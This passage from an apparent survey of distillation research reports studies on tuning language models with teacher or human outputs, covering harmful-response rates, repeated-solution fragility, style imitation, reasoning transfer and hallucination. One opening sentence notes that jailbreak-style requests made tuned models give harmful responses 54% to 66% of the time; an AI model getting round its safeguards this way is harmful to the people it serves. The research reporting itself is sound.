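Predicting human text well is only one kind of quality. Schaffelder and Gatt sent the 8-billion-parameter models harmful requests and had another language model grade the responses. The model tuned on human answers gave seriously harmful responses to 47% of the requests, compared with 4% for the single-source model, 2% for the multi-source model and 1% for the untuned one. Its responses were also worse written, averaging 2.8 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.9 for the other three. When the requests included text designed to get around a model's safeguards, the advantage of the synthetic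 data disappeared. All three tuned models gave seriously harmful responses 54% to 66% of the time, compared with 38% for the untuned one.

### Training repeatedly on the same solutions

Some methods for teaching a model to reason use a thousand or fewer worked solutions, each repeated 5 to 15 times. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) tested whether the result lasts through later training. The student, a 9-billion-parameter model that already solved 94.7% of the test problems, trained on its own correct solutions to other maths problems. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of matrices added to the model's fixed weights.

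Sheikh gave three copies the same number of updates. The first was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the second on 4,480 solutions once each. The third was trained on the first copy's 579 problems about eight times each, with a different correct solution each time. Sheikh then trained each adapter further on everyday instructions written by people, either for one pass at the original learning rate or for 20 updates at three times that rate. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

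| Reasoning training | Right after it | After one pass of instructions | After 20 faster updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 |
| 579 solutions, repeated | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| 579 problems, new solution each time | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 |

The damage comes from repeating the same texts, because the copy trained on the same problems with new solutions lost nothing. The damage also appeared when the repeated solutions came from a stronger model, and two further runs with the student's own solutions showed an effect in the same direction. The size of the loss varied greatly, from 13 to 61 points under the faster updates, and nothing measured before the later training predicted it.

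Five updates of further reasoning training restored nearly all of the lost reasoning ability, so it had not been erased. Merging the adapter into the model and starting a new one prevented the loss from one pass of instruction training. Under the faster updates, however, the copy trained on repeated solutions still lost about 9 points more than the copy trained on each solution once.

These results apply to skills the model already has. On an artificial task it could not do, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7, repeated solutions mainly hindered learning. The copy trained on them solved 37.9% of new problems right after training, against 66.3% for the copy that saw each solution once. Sheikh did not test repeated human solutions, which may be just as fragile, so the finding is a warning about small datasets more than about teachers.

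### Style without ability

In 2023 many developers were tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers and reporting that the tuned models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared online and similar data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but the researchers argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such students copy a teacher's style without its ability.

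Tests with checkable answers gave a different result. On factual questions from Natural Questions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 17% before tuning and 10% after, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The students had learned the form of the answers. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned model also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily tuned model did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT repeated its own list format about as often when asked again.

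Tuning the same model on 6,000 short factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT raised its score to 22%, so a teacher's answers can improve a student when the training data cover the task. The fall from 17% to 10% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test requires an exact match and a model trained on long conversational answers may give a correct answer in the wrong form. The experiment also had no student trained on human conversations, so it can't show that ChatGPT's answers were a worse source than people's.

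Students that learn from written-out reasoning seem to acquire more than its style. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested six students that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. The students averaged 90.0% on six kinds of arithmetic and logic problem, against 85.7% for ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. But they were worse at matching their effort to the difficulty of the problem. The length of R1's reasoning had a correlation of 0.64 with the time people took on the same problems, compared with 0.53 for the ordinary models and 0.34 for the students. The students also wrote about 2.4 times as much per correct answer as the ordinary models, on easy and hard problems alike.

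Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, traced the origins of sentences that distilled students write on problems they haven't seen. They compared each sentence's probability under the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it. A sentence much more probable under the teacher than under the original student probably came from the teacher. Such sentences appeared throughout the answers, most often near the beginning, and correct answers tended to contain more of them. That link to correctness is only a correlation, but they also selected training examples rich in such sentences, and students trained on those examples improved.

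Distillation also strengthened habits that teacher and student already shared, and in the smaller models those habits were more common in wrong answers. According to *ReJump* (2025), distilled models inherit their teacher's overthinking and its habit of exploring alternatives, which can help on number puzzles but hurt on standard maths problems. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes small distilled models that repeat themselves and reconsider until they run out of space without answering.

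Facts seem to transfer less well than reasoning. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that models made by distillation alone invent more facts than their non-reasoning counterparts, and *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) draws a similar contrast in its title. Gudibande and colleagues' objection therefore still holds for knowledge that the training answers don't cover.

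A student can also get worse at skills its training data doesn't cover. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter student trained on 17,000 reasoning examples kept most of its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions. But its score on maths problems in several languages fell from 42.3 to between 31 and 39, depending on the teacher and training method.

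### Which losses come from the mode and which from the teacher

If a student loses something because it was trained only on the teacher's most probable outputs, sampling from the teacher or using several teachers should reduce the loss. If the loss comes from the teacher's own errors, sampling will reproduce them, and the student needs human data or a better teacher.

Most of the rare-word loss in Ding and colleagues' autoregressive students seems to come from keeping only one of the teacher's outputs. Their teacher's accuracy on rare words was 73.0%, about the same as that of the larger student trained on human translations. Errors like "Newmarquette" come from the teacher, which had seen the name too rarely to learn it. The narrower range of the single-source Llama models also comes partly from the sampling settings, which left out the least probable words.

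In Dankers and Raunak's experiments, how often students produced repetitive loops depended partly on the teacher's decoding method. When the teacher used beam search instead of greedy decoding, English–German students produced fewer loops than a same-sized model trained on human translations. They still shared far more translations with the teacher than that model did, and memorisation fell only in some cases, so better search does not remove what the teacher has memorised.

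They then fine-tuned the teacher for 200 steps on 500,000 sentences that it translated confidently and almost exactly as the human translator had. Its students produced 59% fewer loops and 24% fewer memorised translations, though the second figure varied widely between languages, and BLEU barely dropped. Fine-tuning the teacher on random sentences instead led to 10% more loops in the students' output.
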